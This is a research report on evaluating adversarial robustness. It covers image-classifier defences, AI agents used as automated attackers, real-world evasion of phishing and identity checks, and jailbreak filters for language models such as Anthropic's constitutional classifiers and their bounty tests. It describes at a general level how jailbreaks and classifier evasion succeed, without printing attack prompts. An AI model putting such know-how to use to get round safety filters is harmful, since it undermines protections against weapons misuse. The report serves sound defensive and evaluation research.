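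*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false. In the same way, a serious flaw in an evaluation is reason enough not to believe the claim, even if nobody has broken the defence. The defence may be sound, but its designers still have to show that.

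### Results that a working attack cannot produce

Readers can spot some flaws in an evaluation from its published figures. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues describes several results that should make readers suspect a weak attack before they credit the defence. Most follow from the principle that an attacker who can do everything another attacker can should do at least as well.

A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, because it could take the single step and stop. Croce and colleagues point out that one-step attacks often did better in the designers' own tests of a self-supervised purifier, and a stronger attack later broke the defence. A larger perturbation budget should never help the classifier either, since every smaller change is still allowed. If the budget keeps growing, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. On CIFAR-10, changes of 51 colour steps already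 make most images unrecognisable, so high accuracy at that budget means the attack is failing.

An attacker who has the gradient should do better than one who can only send queries, and much better than one who adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this separately for each image. If queries or noise often fool the classifier on images where the gradient attack failed, the defence is probably masking its gradient.

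The attack must also run long enough to converge. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though a few defences have needed a million. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls. Designers can't rule out longer attacks by assumption, because almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

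Evaluators who run several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but only 30 images survive both.

A threat model can let the defender keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to the classifier's scores fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones.

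An evaluation must assume that the attacker knows the defence exists. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker who knew nothing about them, but only to show that some failed even then. By 2019 they regretted not having explained this purpose, and asked researchers to stop citing the test as a reason to study such a weak attacker. Many recent defences for CLIP still rely on this kind of test.

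Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, failed to pass them all. The warning signs can discredit an evaluation, but their absence doesn't show that the attack was strong.

### What AutoAttack contains

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed this partly on researchers having to choose settings for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with every setting fixed in advance.

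Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with steps twice as large as the budget, to explore widely. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continue from the best image found. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid vanishing gradients:

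$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the classifier's score for the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores. If a picture of a cat scores 12 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 4 for "fox", the loss is $-(12-8)/(12-4)=-0.5$. A network that multiplies all its scores by 100 gives the same answers, but its probability for "cat" rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes zero. The loss above is still −0.5, so the attack can still use its gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

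The third attack, FAB, finds the smallest change to the input that it can that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with up to 5,000 queries instead of gradients, so it may succeed against a defence that masks the classifier's gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. They recommend the set as the "minimal test" for a new defence.

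RobustBench ranks models by their AutoAttack score, so it excludes models on which AutoAttack is unreliable. If a model's gradient is zero, three of the four attacks have no search direction. If a model is randomised, the gradient changes from one draw to the next, and Square Attack can keep a change that only seemed to help because of a lucky draw. If a model runs an optimisation for each input, its gradient may vanish, explode or be unavailable. Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions may hold back useful designs. For the same reasons, a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness for many of the test-time defences in this report.

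### Extra steps for test-time defences

Croce and colleagues added several steps to the 2019 checklist. An evaluator should attack the static model, which is the classifier without its test-time defence, and test the resulting images on the full defence, including those that raised the static model's loss without fooling it. The full defence should also be more robust than the static model under black-box attacks. If it is more robust only under gradient attacks, the advantage probably comes from gradients that don't help the attacker.

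The evaluator also has to attack the full system directly, and may need to try several approximations of its gradient. The hedge defence, for example, adjusts each image in 20 steps. Croce and colleagues built attack images against a five-step version, which was easier to attack, and tested them on the 20-step version. The defence's accuracy was 61.1% on these images, compared with 65.9% on images built against the static model. The static model alone had 63.0% accuracy, so whether the defence seemed to help or harm depended on the attack.

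An attack designed for a defence should be stronger than one that ignores it. In the original evaluation of AID-purifier, the designed attack was not stronger, which could have been taken as a sign that the attack was faulty. In a re-test, the purifier had 56.0% accuracy against attacks transferred from the static model and 43.8% against a direct attack.

When a defence uses randomness, the evaluator can average over many draws or fix the random seed. Fixing the seed shows how much of the result depends on unpredictability. It lowered contrastive purification's score from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed about two points. If an attack still fails with all randomness removed, Carlini and colleagues advise suspecting the attack and repairing it before gradually restoring the randomness.

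### Planting a mistake for the attack to find

All these checks look for signs of a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack's strength directly, by changing the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and seeing whether the attack finds it. Their test works as follows for each image:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the clean image. Some stay well inside the budget and the others use all of it.
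2. Run the copies through the defended network and record the signals just before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "inner" for the clean image and the mildly altered copies, and "edge" for the copies that use the whole budget. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack from the clean image. It succeeds if it finds any permitted image that the new network labels "edge".

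The copies from step 1 prove that such images exist. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack before probably still does. If an attack misses the planted examples, its failure to find any in the real defence can't support a claim that none exist.

If random search finds the planted examples about as often as the attack does, the test is too easy to be informative. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds on at least 95% of images. If the attack doesn't reach 95% on any version, it fails the test.

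Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test, which checks whether an attack can find a planted adversarial example, to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Eleven evaluations failed, and other researchers had already broken nine of the defences involved. One of the remaining two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted example for only 4% of images. A bug had let the network's internal averages change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and ran the attack for longer, it passed the test perfectly and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector whose claimed accuracy of 99% fell below 12%.

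The attack originally used to evaluate the detector ignored the detector. To catch this error, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test, one in which the planted examples are images that the detector accepts and another in which the attack has to find images that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack failed both, finding planted examples for 26% of images in the first and 63% in the second.

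Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't detect this bug because the modified network always classifies the clean image correctly. In four other cases, the attack failed the test but had still broken the defence. A failed test therefore means the true robustness may be even lower than measured.

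The test suits purifiers and other defences that end in an ordinary last layer. Designers of other kinds of defence would have to build their own version. If a defence is random, a planted example may also stop working on the next draw, which is probably why Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few images for mixup inference. Fixing the seed avoids this problem.

### Two figures for a random defence

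A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between randomised defences. Suppose two have 90% accuracy under attack. One classifies 90% of the images correctly on every try and the rest incorrectly on every try. The other has an independent 90% chance of classifying any image correctly on each try. If the attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one mistake, the first defence still has 90% accuracy, but the second has 35%. After 100 tries, the second defence's accuracy is almost zero.

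An evaluation should report both the figure for repeated tries and the average, because the first counts one mistake in 100 tries the same as 100 mistakes.

To calculate the second figure, an evaluator classifies each finished attack image many times, estimates the probability $p$ that the classifier labels it correctly, and averages $p^N$ over the images, where $N$ is the number of tries. Averaging $p$ first and then raising the average to the power $N$ would wrongly give both defences 35%.

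### Searching a small slice completely

Lucas and colleagues run a grid search over a slice with between one and six directions in which to change the image. The search requires a fixed seed if the defence is random. They try 1,001 settings when there is one direction and nine settings per direction when there are six, which gives up to 531,441 images. They then run random search and projected gradient descent in the same slice, and count the images for which each method finds a mistake.

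On an undefended network, ten runs of projected gradient descent found a mistake for every image known to have one. On a network defended with k-winners-take-all, ten runs found mistakes for 86% of such images and 20 runs for 91%, while random search found them for 88% and grid search for 95%. If grid search or random search does better than the gradient, the gradient is misleading. More runs narrow the gap, so an evaluator who ran the attack 20 times would have missed far fewer mistakes than one who ran it once.

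Lucas and colleagues conclude that k-winners-take-all does not make adversarial examples less common. These percentages can't show that, because they measure how well each method searches, not how common adversarial examples are. An empty slice also gives little evidence about the other 3,066 or more directions in a CIFAR-10 image. The search is impractical for slow purifiers. At one second per classification, the largest grid would take about six days for one image.

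### Can AI agents do the attacking?

Few researchers take the time to do all this for other people's defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested defences for every ten that proposed them. Automation would help, but Tramèr and colleagues ruled it out for adaptive attacks because no single attack works on every defence. Croce and colleagues also found that the best attack varied by defence, but that nearly all the components of these attacks came from earlier work and the difficulty lay in combining them. A program that can read code and run experiments might search for the right combination for each defence instead of relying on a single attack.

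*AutoAdvExBench*, the 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well language models can break defences. A model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals. The March 2025 version has 51 implementations taken from research code and 24 that researchers had rewritten for a course. The table gives the percentage of defences broken, combining the results from that version with those that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

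| Attacker | Research code (%) | Simplified code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

Much of the difficulty was with software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to accept an image and return an answer in the required form. It obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Some failures were more fundamental. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which cannot guide an attack. When a gradient was misleading, the agent never worked out how to repair it.

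The scores also cannot reach 100%, because some of the defences work. One of these is TRADES, a form of adversarial training, which has 85.4% clean accuracy in the benchmark. In Croce and colleagues' tests, a TRADES network kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, well over half the clean figure, so even an expert would probably fail to break it by the benchmark's definition. A success, on the other hand, may partly come from published attacks that the model saw in training, though showing agents the earlier attack papers did not help them much.

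These figures come from models that are more than a year old, and agents have since become far more capable. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. *AutoDojo* (2026) used an automated attack to test ten defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data an AI agent reads, and found that some still gave protection.

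Image classifiers suit this kind of automation at least as well, because researchers have a large library of attacks and a short program can check whether an altered image is within the perturbation budget and fools the defence. In the March 2025 tests, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so automated attack could become a routine test before publication. Tramèr and colleagues may still be right that no fixed attack will work on every defence, but that no longer means a person has to design each attack.

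An agent that breaks a defence disproves the robustness claim, but an agent may fail only because it could not install the right library. Zimmermann and colleagues' test would make such failures more informative. If the agent can break a version of the defence that contains a planted mistake but cannot break the real one, its failure is some evidence of robustness.

### A one-page reporting standard

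A paper that claims robustness for a test-time defence should do the following. The numbers of tries are suggestions.

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and name anything that the defender keeps secret.
2. Publish the code, the trained model and a single command that classifies an image with the full defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.
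3. Give the clean accuracy, the share of honest inputs refused and the running time, each beside the static model's.
4. Attack the full system, explain how the attack obtains its gradient, and plot accuracy against the number of steps and random draws until it levels off.
5. Plot accuracy against the budget until it falls to the level of guessing.
6. Give results for one-step, random-noise, black-box and transferred attacks as well, and explain any that beat the main attack.
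7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and give the margin of error. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 50%, the margin is about three points either way.
8. Report how often the main attack finds a planted mistake, and how often random search does.
9. For a random defence, give the average accuracy, the accuracy over 10 and 100 tries, and the accuracy with a seed that the attacker knows.
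10. For a defence that learns or stores queries, test a long stream of inputs, including an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it.
11. Save the attack images and use a separate program to check that they stay within the budget.
12. Give an AI agent the code and a stated amount of computation, and publish the best attack it finds.
13. Compare the defence with others at their re-tested accuracy. If a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

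## How do attacks on deployed classifiers differ from the laboratory problem?

In the standard laboratory test, the attacker starts from a clean image and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The attacker knows the model, can try as often as they like, and wins if the model mislabels the image. People who attack deployed spam filters, phishing detectors and identity checks make their own inputs and rarely see the model. They want money or an audience, so fooling the classifier is only one step towards their goal.

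### Attacks in the field

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any attacker had used gradients. They then studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, which imitate the pages of well-known companies to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages and left them to human analysts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. Attackers had used decades-old tricks in a small subset of the rest.

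NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the same study in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It reports 4,600 uncertain pages, 100 of them adversarial. The attackers cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

This evidence can't rule out gradient attacks. The analysts saw only pages on which the detector was unsure, so they would have missed any that it got confidently wrong, and attacks that maximise the loss tend to cause confident errors. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients even if no one can prove it. But few attackers have a reason to do anything harder than blurring an image if that is enough to evade the detector.

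Attacks on face recognition have been just as crude. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. According to NIST, people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up photographs and videos of someone else. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed, so the figure doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Gilmer and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that attackers would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses.

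Other supposedly real attacks were demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Academics ran others without malice, sometimes against production systems, and it is unclear who else would want to carry them out.

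A phishing page that evades the detector must still fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, tested 126 people on pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages deceived most participants, but others deceived few. A detector's error rate therefore overstates the harm, because it includes pages that few people would trust.

### Which laboratory assumptions matter in use?

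In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 machine-learning practitioners. About 17% had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack on the machine learning itself. In three of those cases, inputs fooled a model. One involved job applicants gaming a recruitment system, and the other two involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which may have been accidents.

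*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 271 practitioners. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack needs. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

Hiding a model protects it less than these figures suggest. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) had fine-tuned somebody else's model, so an attacker who can get the same starting model can practise on something similar. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) represents such an attacker as following the same procedure as a gradient attack, but picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. This attacker mainly needs more tries, because there is no gradient to show which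 changes are worth trying.

The number of tries an attacker gets varies widely between systems. The table compares the limits practitioners reported with the number of queries 11 published black-box attacks needed. Another 19.1% of participants did not answer.

| Queries an outsider may send | Practitioners (%) | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
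| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6 | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on the range of query limits that is rarest in practice. This slightly understates how widely the attacks apply, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on the roughly 24% of systems with higher limits. Goodfellow's test set attack often needs only a few dozen queries, so it could work even against some of the systems that allow fewer than 100.

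The percentages also give each project equal weight, regardless of how many people it affects. A small firm's internal tool counts as much as a spam filter with a billion users, even though attackers can query large public services most easily. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online forums, and about a third of participants worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees.

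Many deployed systems also give attackers little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers stop bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system's response draws on several layers and is delayed, so spammers may not know which of their actions gave them away, or even that a classifier was involved.

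*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't query these systems, and an attacker can't freely change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. The paper concludes that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. This conclusion suits its case against expensive defences, but the obstacles it lists are real.

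Users can study content filters more easily because they soon find out whether their posts have appeared. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues had watched users test which comments set off the company's abuse and spam filters, then share what they learnt. This is close to Goodfellow's scenario of the anonymous uploader. Users who share results also divide the search among themselves, so a limit on queries per account does little to slow them.

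An attack takes people's time as well as queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos as saying that optimising an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common.

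Researchers have mostly ignored the money and human effort that attacks and defences require. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

The laboratory assumption that fits practice worst is that an attacker starts with a clean test image and changes it slightly. A fraudster in a wig has not done this, so no perturbation budget describes the attack. Attackers face other limits instead: malware still has to run, a phishing page still has to persuade, and an intruder's traffic still has to reach its target. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore little evidence of how well these systems resist attack. Goodfellow's point about repetition applies much better to deployed systems, at least where attackers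 can see the result of each try.

Nearly all of this field evidence dates from 2020 to 2023. Attackers chose crude methods partly because sophisticated ones took skilled labour, and AI agents have since made that labour much cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues' economic argument still holds, but attackers may no longer have an economic reason to prefer blurring a picture to computing a gradient.

### NIST on the available defences

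NIST judges that adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification have held up as defences against misleading inputs. Formal verification uses logic or similar techniques to prove what a network will do. Of the three, only smoothing is a test-time defence. NIST cites the re-tests by Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that other proposals have failed.

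All three defences have drawbacks. Formal verification, for instance, does not scale well to large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use. NIST also reports a trade-off between robustness and fairness, and concludes that building a model that is both accurate and resistant to these attacks is still an open problem.

These defences mostly protect against small changes to a clean input, so they would do little against the masks, wigs and cropped images in NIST's examples. Facebook's layers and the phishing company's analysts are a different kind of protection, because both companies assume that the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

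### Filters for language models

Large language models are now the most prominent systems that classifiers protect. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Companies therefore add classifiers that screen both the prompts and the replies. Attackers can write any prompt, try many and reuse the ones that work.

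*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which topics the model may and may not discuss. For instance, the rules allow the high-school chemistry of household products but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each rule, other software rephrases and translates them, and the team trains two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

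The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the work, reports 183 active participants. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

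That result came from a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised Claude's refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

Anthropic then opened a system to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to get eight questions past it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000 in prizes, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, which no one had done in thousands of hours of the first test.

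Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the choice of target because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a weakness. Sharma and colleagues' answer is reasonable for attackers who know nothing about the subject, but less convincing for attackers who have some training and lack one or two crucial details.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the older design further, found weaknesses and changed it in three ways. An "exchange classifier" now reads the reply together with the request that led to it. That took about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the cheap classifier costs a third as much as the full one and passes on 10% of exchanges, the two together cost

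$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.1\times 1\approx 0.43$$

times as much as running the full classifier on everything.

The third change made the front classifier a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the language model's internal signals. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes those signals to write its reply. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and the decision then combines both scores.

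The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The second column shows extra computation, with the older design set at 100.

| Design | Extra computation | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073 |
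| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then full one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. That is a large saving if the older design added about a quarter, as Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs. During a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the final design monitored conversations without blocking any, it flagged one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless requests refused should be even lower. Few of the image defences in this report come close to that false-alarm rate.

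The gain in security is harder to measure. At the older design's failure rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, so the last row alone is not strong evidence. The three newer designs together had eight failures in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which makes a real improvement more likely. But the tests did not all use the same questions, prizes or underlying language model.

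No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. However, expert testers outside the programme did find some for the earlier of the two, with considerable effort and automated tools. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence that no such jailbreak exists. The one serious failure in the final design took 30 hours to find. That is a long search for one person, but others can use the result without repeating the search until Anthropic changes the classifier.

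### Updating the filter and reasoning for longer

Defenders can respond to a reusable jailbreak by quickly updating the filter. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). Starting with just one example of each type of jailbreak, they used a language model to write many similar ones and retrained a filter on them. This reduced the success rate of attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

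Of the language-model defences, this is the closest to Goodfellow's changing model. It directly addresses repeated attacks, because a jailbreak stops working soon after the defender sees it. It does not stop an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly, and the defender still has to notice the first example. Sharma and colleagues' plain-language rules make a different kind of update easier, because the team can add a forbidden topic and generate training examples for it.

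Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the filters further, including training them on automatically generated attacks and on data closer to real traffic. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is another defence, and it needs no separate classifier. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) reported that this made two of OpenAI's reasoning models more resistant to many kinds of attack. In many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, although the models had no special training against them. In some important cases, more reasoning did not help.

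*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models, but noted that the tests assumed attackers could not see the reasoning. Under the assumption that attackers could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step is another chance to write something harmful. The defence therefore depends on the developer hiding the reasoning from users, just as DiffPure depends on attackers not knowing its random numbers.

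### Are these problems harder than the old ones?

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2026) argues that the move to language models has made matters worse, because researchers now study problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of its four authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic.

Attack success is hard to define because there is no formal rule for deciding when an answer is harmful, whereas anyone can check whether a classifier called a cat a dog. There is also no natural perturbation budget, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it.

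Text classifiers are harder to defend because text consists of separate words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. Gradients therefore help so little that optimising an attack is close to random search, and people often find the best attacks. This leaves defenders without a strong automatic attack to train against, and without a set limit on the size of the attacker's changes within which they could prove a classifier robust.

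Evaluation is less reliable because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful answers. Many leading models are also closed, and companies change them without notice, so outside researchers who repeat a test can't be sure they are testing the same system.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their own view, including that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from a toy problem to real security. Researchers could have invented a budget for text, for example by limiting attackers to a short prefix, but mostly chose not to. The field evidence supports this objection, since real attackers do not keep to a budget either.

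Preventing a behaviour may also be easier than classifying inputs correctly. An image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, while a language model never needs to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that detectors of adversarial images seemed to have a similar advantage until stronger attacks broke them.

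A more practical objection is that layers of imperfect protection may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but warn that secrecy and complexity prevent the thorough testing needed to measure how much. Whether imperfect protection is enough probably depends on the harm. Facebook can tolerate some spam getting through all four layers, but a single failure in a filter against weapons instructions may be serious.

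The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack, as OpenAI's work on reasoning suggests. Rando and colleagues see this as progress against typical attacks, but very little progress against the worst ones.

Cunningham and colleagues' results partly contradict the claim that there has been no progress. The team defined "success" in a usable way by choosing eight questions and a required level of detail in advance, and both false alarms and costs fell substantially. The results in *Claudini* suggest that the claim that people find the best attacks is also becoming outdated.

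Rando and colleagues have the stronger case on evaluation. Language models graded the answers in Anthropic's tests, and outsiders can't rerun those tests on the same system. The published search times also don't show how much protection has improved. Testers averaged 27 hours per universal jailbreak for the older design and took 30 hours to find the one serious failure in the newest.
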